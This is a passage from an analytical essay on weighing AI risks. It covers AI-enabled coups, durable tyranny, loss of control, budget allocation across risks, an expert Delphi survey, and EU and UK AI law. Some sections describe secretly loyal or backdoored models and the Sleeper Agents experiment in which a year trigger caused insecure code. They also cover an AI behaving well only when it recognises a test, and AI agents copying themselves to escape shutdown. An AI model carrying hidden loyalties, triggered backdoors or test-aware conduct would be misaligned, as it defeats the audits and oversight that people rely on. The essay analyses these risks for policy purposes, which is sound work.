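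Nobody has evidence about the final stage, since no state has ever run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. If both rose steadily while labor's share of income fell, their account would be much more convincing.

### AI-enabled coups

A small group could use AI to take power much faster. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the main obstacle to a coup, the need for many other people to cooperate. It describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could commission AI systems that obey him personally, whatever the law requires. An executive or official could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to him and wait until the army had adopted them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's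 at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

South Korea shows how much it matters that soldiers and police can resist orders. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got inside and voted it down within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the next April, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders halfheartedly. Machines built to obey the president would have carried out those orders without hesitation. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to refuse.

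There is also some evidence that secret loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. It would be much harder to hide a political loyalty in systems that an army tests and uses every day, and nobody is known to have done it.

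The present-day harm is that a few companies and officials control the most capable AI with little outside supervision. For this to lead to a coup, armed forces would have to give AI control of enough weapons to carry one out, without building in independent checks, and someone with access would have to want power badly enough to try. Governments can make sure the checks are built in. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, and wants to ban their domestic use. Davidson and his coauthors recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful ones.

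A coup could be existential if the new regime lasts or if the coup leads to extinction. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because they would have to trust AI systems with the use of force and could not easily use other humans to keep those systems under control. If this is right, preventing coups should be a priority even for someone who cares only about extinction.

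### A tyranny that lasts

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people have often turned on them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them. A permanent tyranny would therefore have to control its own generals and ministers as well as the public.

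Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January, explains how AI might make this possible. He considers the misuse of AI to seize power probably a greater worry than its misuse by individuals and small groups, and describes four tools:

- armed drones that could defeat any army or follow every citizen;
- surveillance that could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so;
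- personal AI companions that could learn a user's character over years and shape their opinions;
- an AI strategist that could plan how to use the other three.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party. Democracies that lead in AI come second, because a few people could operate these tools without needing the many officials who might object. He worries less about other autocracies with large data centers. He ranks AI companies last, including his own, but notes that they could use their products to manipulate millions of users.

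One objection is that the same technology would help the defenders. Amodei answers that it would help them only if their AI were about as powerful as their opponents', and that a country with a small lead could use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead. A balance of power between countries would not be enough either, because several autocracies could deter one another while each controlled its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

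The first link, from surveillance to weaker opposition, has the best evidence. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But this evidence is about local protests, and China's government might have survived without the cameras. We have only arguments, like Amodei's, that any such regime could last forever, and he says nothing in his essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". A regime can fall when its ruler dies and the heirs quarrel. A ruler could avoid this by leaving power to an AI that never died, but would have to be sure of controlling it, which nobody yet knows how to do.

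Amodei also has a stake in the subject. Critics point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder. His remedies include supplying AI to democratic militaries and refusing to sell advanced chips to China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls it strange to justify new American weapons by the danger of the Chinese government's AI when Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are its most likely victims. He would answer that an autocracy with the best AI could conquer other countries. But a democracy that armed itself for this reason would also have the tools he fears.

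Amodei's proposals for limiting democratic governments are easier to accept. American agencies can buy personal data from private companies and search it in bulk, and he would close this loophole. He would also guarantee anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Both measures would protect people from tyranny whether it lasted ten years or forever.

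### Weaker defenses against loss of control

Damage to democracy could also contribute to an existential catastrophe even if the damage is temporary. Suppose AI agents begin copying themselves across the internet, and the government orders data centers to shut down. Some owners might dismiss the order as a deepfake, and the government's opponents might call it a pretext for censorship. By the time they agreed on the facts, it could be too late to stop the agents.

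The Covid-19 pandemic suggests that trust matters in an emergency. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, compared 177 countries and territories and found lower infection rates where people had more trust in their government and in one another. This is a correlation, and it is less clear that AI contributes much to distrust. Americans' trust in their federal government fell steeply between the 1960s and the 1990s, long before deepfakes existed.

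Regulators can also become too close to the companies they supervise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recommends the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for regulating AI. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. After one crashed in 2018, the agency let the rest keep flying, although its own analysis predicted more crashes unless Boeing fixed the fault. A second crashed within five months, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the airplane, but they might not be able to correct a similar mistake with an AI that had escaped human control.

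Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous AI escapes, and a competent government would contain it nine times out of ten. The risk of disaster is then 1%. If distrust and lobbying reduce the government's success rate to five in ten, the risk rises to 5%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who fears loss of control has good reason to want governments that are trusted and free from corporate capture. This route also needs fewer speculative steps than the others, since it does not require a tyranny that lasts forever.

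### Feedback and recovery

Critics can object that this stretches the word "existential" to cover everything, since almost any harm could contribute to a catastrophe through a long enough chain of events. If a chain requires five events, and each has an even chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of the whole chain is about 3%. With ten events, it is about 0.1%.

Societies also recover from most disasters. Grey and Segerie, who take existential risk seriously, cite an analysis that found a collapse without any recovery extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilizations collapsed separately, whereas a crisis can now spread quickly around the world, as Covid-19 did. This shows that a collapse could be global, but not that survivors could never rebuild. The world economy recovered from Covid-19, with output passing its pre-pandemic level in 2021. Lasting tyranny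 is a more plausible source of permanent harm than collapse, because a tyrant would try to prevent recovery and nobody would be doing so after a collapse.

Supporters of the single-process view answer that feedback loops make later steps more likely once the first have happened. This is plausible, but not every feedback loop makes harm grow without limit. Suppose a scandal reduces trust, and each further loss of trust is half as large as the one before. The total loss, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds twice the first loss. If each loss is instead 10% larger than the one before, the twenty-first is nearly seven times as large as the first, and the losses keep growing. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate which kind of loop society is in.

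Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the people who would notice what was happening and fight it through strikes, elections and new laws. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, but reply that economic pressure would weaken political resistance too. Jedlička is right that they give resistance too little weight. He does not assume that it would make people safer, though, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, possibly before such AI exists.

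AI could also weaken resistance by replacing workers who might otherwise strike and by helping police find protesters before they can organize.

### Which harms deserve extra weight

A present-day harm is more plausibly an early stage of an existential catastrophe if it makes people less able to correct other mistakes. The harms in the dispute differ greatly in how much they do this.

| Present-day harm | Effect on people's ability to correct mistakes | Case for treating it as an existential risk |
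|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of a government's critics | The state can stop them before they organize | Strong, if the state also controls its own officials |
| Control of the most capable AI by a few people | They may no longer need anyone's cooperation | Strong |
| Faked political media | Voters are misled, but can still remove a government | Moderate, mainly because it weakens emergency responses |
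| Unfair refusals of medical care | Patients can still sue and journalists can still investigate | Weak |
| Biased hiring software | Rejected applicants lose income, but can still sue and vote | Weak, unless exclusion lasts for generations |

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that experts also rate the concentration of power as one of the gravest AI risks of the next five years. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications.

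Someone who gives priority to existential risk should therefore put serious effort into limiting surveillance and preventing anyone from gaining sole control of advanced AI. The argument gives them much less reason to work on hiring software. But people who campaign against biased software would be unwise to respond by calling it an existential risk. They would be accepting that a harm matters only if it might end in catastrophe, and their case would depend on its weakest claim, that biased software could lead to one. Osorio's arrest was a serious injustice to him, even though it probably made no difference to humanity's long-term prospects.

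## Dividing effort across a portfolio of AI risks

A person can rank extinction first among the dangers of AI without wanting all the money, staff and political effort to go to preventing it. Even after ranking the problems as a whole, someone dividing a budget has to compare what the next million dollars would achieve against each one. Heart disease kills more people than any other illness, but no health service spends its whole budget on it, because at some point another million dollars does more good in the maternity ward.

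People who write about AI risk often recommend working on a mixture of risks without explaining how to divide the effort. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of research on making AI systems do what people intend, recommends "a balanced portfolio of efforts" that gives every kind of risk the attention it deserves. This leaves open how much effort each kind should get. A portfolio here is a set of risks among which someone deliberately divides effort, and economists have a standard rule for dividing it.

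### The allocation rule

The marginal benefit of work on a risk is the harm that the next unit of effort would prevent. If a unit of effort would prevent more harm when spent on a different risk, moving it there increases the total harm prevented. Effort should therefore move between risks until the marginal benefit is the same for all of them.

Suppose a government has 100 units of effort to divide among extinction, mass surveillance and discrimination, and that the harm it prevents follows a simple formula:

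benefit = weight × √effort

The harm prevented in each area equals a weight times the square root of the effort spent on it. The weights are 3 for extinction, 2 for surveillance and 1 for discrimination. Each weight is the benefit of the first unit of effort, which depends on the expected harm and on how well people know how to reduce it. Four times the effort prevents only twice as much harm, because people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first.

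If the government puts all 100 units of effort into preventing extinction, the benefit is 3 × √100 = 30. The hundredth unit adds only 0.15 to that total, but it would add 1 if the government moved it to discrimination. The government should therefore keep moving units until no move increases the total benefit, which happens when the marginal benefit is the same for all three risks. With this formula, the marginal benefit is the weight divided by twice the square root of the effort, so it is equal when effort is proportional to the square of the weight. Here that ratio is 9 to 4 to 1, which gives extinction about 64 units, surveillance 29 and discrimination 7.

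| Extinction | Surveillance | Discrimination | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 33 | 33 | 33 | 34.6 |
| 50 | 33 | 17 | 36.8 |
| 64 | 29 | 7 | 37.4 |

The best division prevents a quarter more harm than spending everything on extinction, even though extinction has the largest weight. The 50–33–17 division allocates effort in proportion to the weights. This resembles the advice in ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, which Saeri and colleagues summarize as giving each risk effort in proportion to its expected harm. Following that advice in this example loses less than 2% of the benefit. A government that roughly follows the rule therefore loses little compared with one that gives a serious risk nothing.

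The result depends entirely on diminishing returns. If each unit spent on reducing extinction risk always prevented 3 units of harm, and each unit spent on the other two risks always prevented 2 and 1 respectively, the government should spend all 100 units on extinction risk. Someone who wants it to do that has to show that returns on reducing extinction risk hardly diminish.

For a small donor, marginal returns usually barely diminish, because $1,000 is too little to use up the best opportunities in any field. The donor should therefore give it all to whichever cause has the highest marginal benefit at the time. A donor who gives only to extinction research and a government that divides its budget three ways may be following the same rule.

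### Two moral views and one budget

People can agree on every fact and still weight the risks differently. One person can also be half convinced that the number of lives at stake matters most and half convinced that society owes most to the people it now treats unfairly. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty.

Suppose the fairness view reverses the weights, with 1 for extinction, 2 for surveillance and 3 for discrimination. A budget based only on this view would give them 7, 29 and 64 units. Someone with equal confidence in both views could average the two plans, which is the same as allocating half the budget according to each view. The result is 36, 29 and 36 (which add up to 101 because of rounding). They could instead average the weights and make one plan from those. Every risk would then have a weight of 2 and get 33 units. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister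 Bykvist and Toby Ord defend an approach of this second kind, in which a person picks the option with the highest expected value across the moral theories they find plausible.

The choice of method makes little difference in this example. Judged by its own weights, each side gets a benefit of about 34.6 from either compromise, compared with 37.4 if it controlled the whole budget and 26.7 if the other side did. Two people with opposite views would therefore do better on average by compromising than by tossing a coin for control of the budget.

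The methods give very different results when the weights under one view are much larger. A longtermist who counts future people might give extinction a weight of 3,000. Averaging the weights then puts almost the whole budget into preventing extinction. Even a person with 1% confidence in longtermism and 99% in the fairness view would spend about 99 of the 100 units on it. With equal confidence in the two views, averaging the plans instead gives 54, 14 and 32 units.

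Averaging weights requires a way to compare units of value across theories, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Averaging plans avoids that problem, but a theory on which the choice hardly matters then counts as much as one on which it matters enormously. Averaging plans still seems better for a public budget, because the citizens who hold these views have equal claims to a say, and nobody should be able to win the whole budget by multiplying their weights by a thousand.

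### A guaranteed minimum for rights

Both methods treat discrimination as a quantity to trade off against the others. If the argument from rights is correct, when the police jail a man because of a false match, he has a claim that greater benefits elsewhere cannot cancel. A government can respect such claims by first setting aside what it needs to fulfill its duties to individuals, then using the rule to divide the rest.

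Suppose it takes 20 units to investigate every serious complaint about discrimination and give each person a fair hearing, and the government guarantees that amount. With the original weights of 3, 2 and 1, it divides the other 80 units in the ratio 9 to 4, giving about 55 to extinction and 25 to surveillance. The total benefit falls from 37.4 to 36.7, or about 2%. If the government had already compromised between the two moral views by averaging the original plans or weights, discrimination would already have more than 20 units, so the guarantee would not reduce the total benefit.

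The minimum should depend on what the duties cost, not on a percentage chosen in advance. With a fixed percentage, an agency could spend its 20 units on conferences and still appear to have respected people's rights.

If the duties require 90 units, the guarantee would leave almost nothing for reducing extinction risk, and the government would again have to decide when a possible catastrophe justifies overriding rights. If imposing extinction risk on people also violates their rights, the government might owe them minimum protection against that too.

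### What 272 experts ranked highest

A government that wants to use the rule still needs weights. One possible source is a study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed every round.

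The experts considered 24 AI risks, though each rated only those in their own areas of expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

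A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage that can't be priced, such as a global collapse of democracy. This threshold is much lower than Grey and Segerie's 800 million people affected, and far below extinction. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
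|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with skills such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states release unsafe systems because they are racing one another. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimates for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and every risk stayed above 5%.

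Neither discrimination nor loss of privacy is among the five most severe risks. They are also missing from the top five when Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led that list with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation and influence, which includes malicious surveillance, with 22.1%. The experts put threats to democracy near the top and unfair treatment lower, so they did not simply rank future dangers above present ones. They still gave discrimination at least a 5% chance of reaching the catastrophic level.

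These probabilities are probably too high, because the experts specialize in AI risk and some nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The financial threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already caused more damage than that each year. If the threshold applies to total losses over the five years, a risk that costs the world slightly more than $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe.

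It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. A reader commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a forum post announcing the study, asked whether the answers would change much if they covered harm from every source. If they wouldn't, AI may have become associated with dangers that exist anyway. A budget for AI governance should count only the harm that governance could prevent.

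### Deaths and the loss of democracy

In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, mean severity is the average of the five severity levels, weighted by probability. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. Measured in deaths, the first would kill at most 99 people, while the second would kill at least half a million in expectation.

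One anonymous expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm. That averages 3.3, only slightly below the scores for the five risks in the table, even though this expert gave catastrophe no chance. The average doesn't show how likely catastrophe is, which is what people who fear extinction care about.

The catastrophic level also has no upper limit. A disaster that killed just over a million people would score 5, and so would extinction, which would kill about 8,200 times as many. A government therefore cannot use these scores to decide whether to prioritize preventing extinction over preventing other catastrophes.

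Putting different kinds of harm on one scale creates a further difficulty. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, lists ten kinds, including harms to democratic norms and privacy as well as deaths and financial losses, and it told experts to use the highest level that any of them reached. The catastrophic level is set at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That works out at $100,000 a life, while American agencies value a life at about $13 million. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 8,000 deaths.

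There is no standard way to weigh the loss of democracy against the loss of lives. The scale puts "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues concede that it might be closer to 100 million. If so, a risk that could end in permanent tyranny deserves much more weight than its score suggests. The scale also doesn't account for how many people lose their freedom or for how long, though the right figure surely depends on both.

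Researchers could do better by asking people what risks they would take. Suppose each of 50 million citizens would accept up to an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of death to avoid ten years of dictatorship. Those ten years would then be as bad as 50,000 deaths in the citizens' own judgment. The answers would at least come from the public, though they would vary with the wording, as AI researchers' estimates of extinction do. People who have lived under a dictator might also answer very differently from people who have not.

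Even a perfect severity scale would not provide the weights for the allocation rule, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The two scenarios offer a hint, as pragmatic mitigations cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half and from power centralization by about two fifths. But the experts may have imagined different measures, and the researchers cannot tell whether a large fall means a risk is easy to reduce.

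The categories also overlap, which is one reason MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the probabilities. An engineered pathogen could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a government that gave each category a separate budget might fund work on the same danger twice. The study is more useful as a check on spending. A government that spends nothing on power centralization, which ranks near the top by both severity and concern, should have to explain why.

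### Measures that reduce several risks at once

Some measures work against more than one risk, and a government should count all their benefits when it sets its budget. In the example, the marginal benefit is the same for all three risks once the government has divided its effort well. A measure that helps against all three is then worth more than specialized work if it is more than a third as effective against each risk as work aimed at that risk alone.

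Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, think such measures exist because present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. The designers of one health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but the system measured need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the system discriminated against them. An advanced AI that pursued a poor substitute for its developers' goal would have a similar fault and far more power.

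Their other main cause is competition without much accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI in the name of efficiency, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressure to make companies hand more and more decisions to AI before anyone has tested it properly. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, who worked on the Delphi study, as calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

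Brauner and Chan recommend public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social impact. Incident reporting, liability and whistleblower protection, which they don't list, would address the same lack of accountability.

Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think they could also catch AI systems that undermine human control. The two kinds of audit need different tests. An auditor can measure bias by comparing the software's errors for different groups across thousands of photographs. An AI that would seize power only when it could succeed might never try during a test, and it might behave well because it recognized the test. One law can require both kinds of audit, but an auditor trained for one may not be able to do the other well.

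Incident reporting lets a regulator see patterns. Fifty wrongful arrests involving the same software suggest a fault that police everywhere should know about, even if each arrest looks like a detective's mistake on its own. A regulator could also compare reports of escaped AI agents. Yet fewer than 30% of the countries that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Reporting helps least with catastrophes that come without a near miss and with harms that nobody notices. For example, a rejected job applicant rarely learns what the hiring software did.

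Liability gives companies a reason to prevent many kinds of harm, including some that legislators did not foresee. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If courts valued each death at $13 million, a company worth $1 trillion would be bankrupt after about 77,000 deaths and would have no financial reason to prevent more. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy, which works only if small accidents happen before a disaster does. Courts would award extra damages for small accidents that could have been disasters, so that companies would pay for the larger risk while they still could.

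Protecting whistleblowers takes very few resources. An employee may know that a company has hidden a test showing that its AI is biased or can help people make weapons. But the protection is useless if nobody inside the company knows about the danger. Many laws also protect only people who report something illegal, so they may not cover an employee who reports a danger that no law forbids.

All these measures are weakest against the concentration of power. A safer model can reduce several risks at once, because the same model might write malware, spread disinformation and help design a weapon. But Saeri and colleagues argue that harms caused by how markets distribute money and power require competition policy and labor protections, because technical safeguards cannot fix them. An AI that passed every audit could still make its owner far too powerful. A government should therefore pay early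 for measures that reduce several risks and keep part of its budget for work on particular ones.

### Separating fields by severity

A funder cannot move effort to where it does the most good if the money is split into separate budgets. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against dividing research in this way. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find that many safety researchers would accept this definition but in practice use the term mainly for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause, and treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

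The name "AI safety" matters because a field's boundaries influence who counts as an expert, who works with whom, where grants go and whom politicians consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic harms to work together more closely, and both groups to take part in political discussions of AI safety. They think people should judge every project on its merits rather than by which kind of harm it addresses.

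The allocation rule supports them, because marginal benefit depends on cost and the chance of success as well as severity. A funder who excludes projects by severity never considers the other two. Suppose a government reserves 90 of its 100 units for preventing extinction and divides the other 10 as well as it can, so that discrimination gets 2. With the original weights, a unit would then do more than twice as much good against discrimination as against extinction, but the government could not move any of the 90 units it had reserved.

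Specialization has advantages, because a lawyer who studies discrimination and a computer scientist who studies deceptive models need different training. But Price worries about "inefficient specialisation", because governments have to regulate for both kinds of risk, and Kasirzadeh warns that separate frameworks leave gaps in which risks can build up unnoticed. Researchers could stay in separate fields as long as somebody compares their projects when dividing the funding.

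A broad definition of AI safety also has a drawback, because an institute could drop its work on extinction, or on bias, and still truthfully say that it spent its whole budget on safety. Publishing how much it spends on each risk would make such a change easy to see.

### Ruin, hidden values and thin spreading

The allocation rule divides effort across AI risks because work on each risk has diminishing returns, and it would divide effort the same way if every result were certain. Investors, by contrast, spread their money because a gain on one share can make up for a loss on another. The term "portfolio", which comes from finance, can therefore mislead, because no improvement in fairness could make up for extinction.

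A better objection from finance is that people should not accept a high risk of ruin for the sake of a good average outcome. The economist A. D. Roy argued in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952) that investors should first make disaster as unlikely as they can. A government could set a maximum acceptable risk of extinction, alongside its guaranteed minimum for rights, and apply the rule to whatever effort is left after meeting both.

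That works only if the government can bring the risk down to the maximum it sets. It might not meet Price's standard from aviation, one accident in ten million flights, even by spending the entire budget. A government that insisted on that standard would neglect every other harm and still fail. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk that nobody can reduce may call for a different response, such as restricting AI or halting its development at the frontier. That would require less money but would restrict liberty more, so the government would have to weigh the loss of liberty separately.

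Another objection is that weights such as 3, 2 and 1 look like measurements but contain moral judgments, for example about whether future people count. That is true, and *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that policymakers with so little evidence cannot avoid relying on values. But every budget implies weights even if the government doesn't state them, and stating them lets citizens dispute them. For example, if benefits are proportional to the square root of effort, a government that splits its spending 90, 9 and 1 is acting as if its weights were about 9.5, 3 and 1.

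A government can also publish the best division of effort under several sets of weights. In the example, surveillance gets 29 units whether extinction or discrimination has the largest weight, so work on it could begin before anyone settles the moral argument.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) questions whether regulators can list AI's harms and deal with each separately. For instance, if surveillance frightens employees out of reporting dangerous AI, protecting privacy also reduces extinction risk. The rule can allow for this by counting a measure's effects on every risk. This makes the arithmetic much harder and the estimates less reliable, but the connections exist even if the calculation leaves them out.

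Dividing effort can also leave every risk with too little. A very small regulator, for example, may be useless. Suppose that work on discrimination achieves nothing until it has 10 units. The 7 units that the rule assigned to it would then be wasted. The government should instead give it 10, because that brings the total benefit to 37.4, compared with 36.1 if it gets nothing. If the minimum useful amount were above about 26 units, giving it nothing would be better, unless people had a right to that work.

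Thresholds can also favor concentrating on extinction. An international agreement might be worthless until nearly every country with advanced chips had joined. If work on extinction achieved nothing below 80 units, the government should devote 80 to it and leave 16 for surveillance and 4 for discrimination. Supporters of putting extinction first would have a strong case if they could show that such a threshold exists and that the government has the resources to reach it.

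Thresholds are also a reason for individual organizations to specialize. An institute with fifty researchers may do best to study one danger well, provided that others study the rest and somebody checks for gaps.

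## How laws, institutions and coalitions divide their effort now

No government publishes the weights it gives to different AI risks, but laws and budgets imply some. One can compare governments by the risks each law or institution covers, the duties it creates, how those duties are enforced, and what officials have since dropped or delayed.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both biased hiring software and runaway AI, but under different rules. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. These bans took effect in February 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

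Other uses are legal but "high-risk". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. Developers of high-risk systems will have to check their training data for bias, keep records, and make sure a person can oversee and overrule the system. Many public bodies will also have to assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

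The act also requires all companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks. Extinction is not a separate category, but weapons and loss of control cover the main routes to it.

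The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and elevators. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the final vote, cites competitiveness, legal certainty and simpler rules as officials' reasons for the change. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that businesses had also worried that the technical standards they needed were not ready, a concern that, like the officials' reasons, is unrelated to extinction.

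The sixteen-month delay could have permanent effects. The act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later changes the design significantly. A company that sells biased hiring software to private employers in November 2027 may therefore never have to make it comply.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on AI models, which have applied since August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can also demand access to a model or ask a provider to withdraw one. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so it is not yet clear how strict it will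 be.

For now, the EU can fine a company that ignores the risk of losing control of its model, but it cannot use the high-risk rules against a company whose software marks women down. A rejected applicant has to rely on older equality and data protection laws. The timing is more simply explained by late standards for high-risk systems than by a decision to put extinction first. Experts had already finished a code of practice for the model duties in July 2025. The Omnibus also tightened some rules on present-day harms by banning AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent and halving the extra time companies had to start marking AI-generated content.

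The code of practice offers better evidence for the distraction argument. It is a voluntary document that shows companies one way to meet their duties. Its drafters divided risks into two tiers, and in March 2025 their third draft changed the lower tier from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, objected that discrimination and privacy were now on the optional list, although the act's preamble mentions both as risks. CDT blamed a narrow reading of the law, on which a risk is systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. That reading would cover a pathogen designed with AI's help but not biased hiring, because much simpler software can cause biased hiring.

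Campaigners protested, and CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) told the Commission that the code must not abandon fundamental rights. They won part of what they wanted. Under the final code, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says include risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes. But companies have much more discretion to conclude that their models pose no systemic risk of discrimination than to skip the weapons assessment.

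Concern about catastrophe may well have influenced that ranking. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. But the companies were also lobbying for a weaker code, and a shorter list of compulsory tests suited them.

### Britain

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their effects on society, as well as misuse and loss of control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as AI's use in weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

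The British government's decision to stop testing AI models for bias was an explicit trade. It justified the choice by the severity of other risks, which is also the main argument for putting extinction first. However, the announcement was mostly about crime and national security, and included present-day harms such as fraud and child abuse. Politics probably mattered too. Three days before the announcement, at the Paris summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, had criticized strict regulation of AI and promised to keep American AI free of "ideological bias". If the British government wanted good relations with Washington, it had a reason to drop the bias testing, whatever it thought about extinction.

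The institute cannot force a company to do anything, so the change took away no one's legal rights. British regulators can still act against biased software under equality and data protection law. But in 2025 Parliament relaxed the limits on important decisions that software makes alone, in a law meant partly to promote economic growth.

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's and may not get one soon. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

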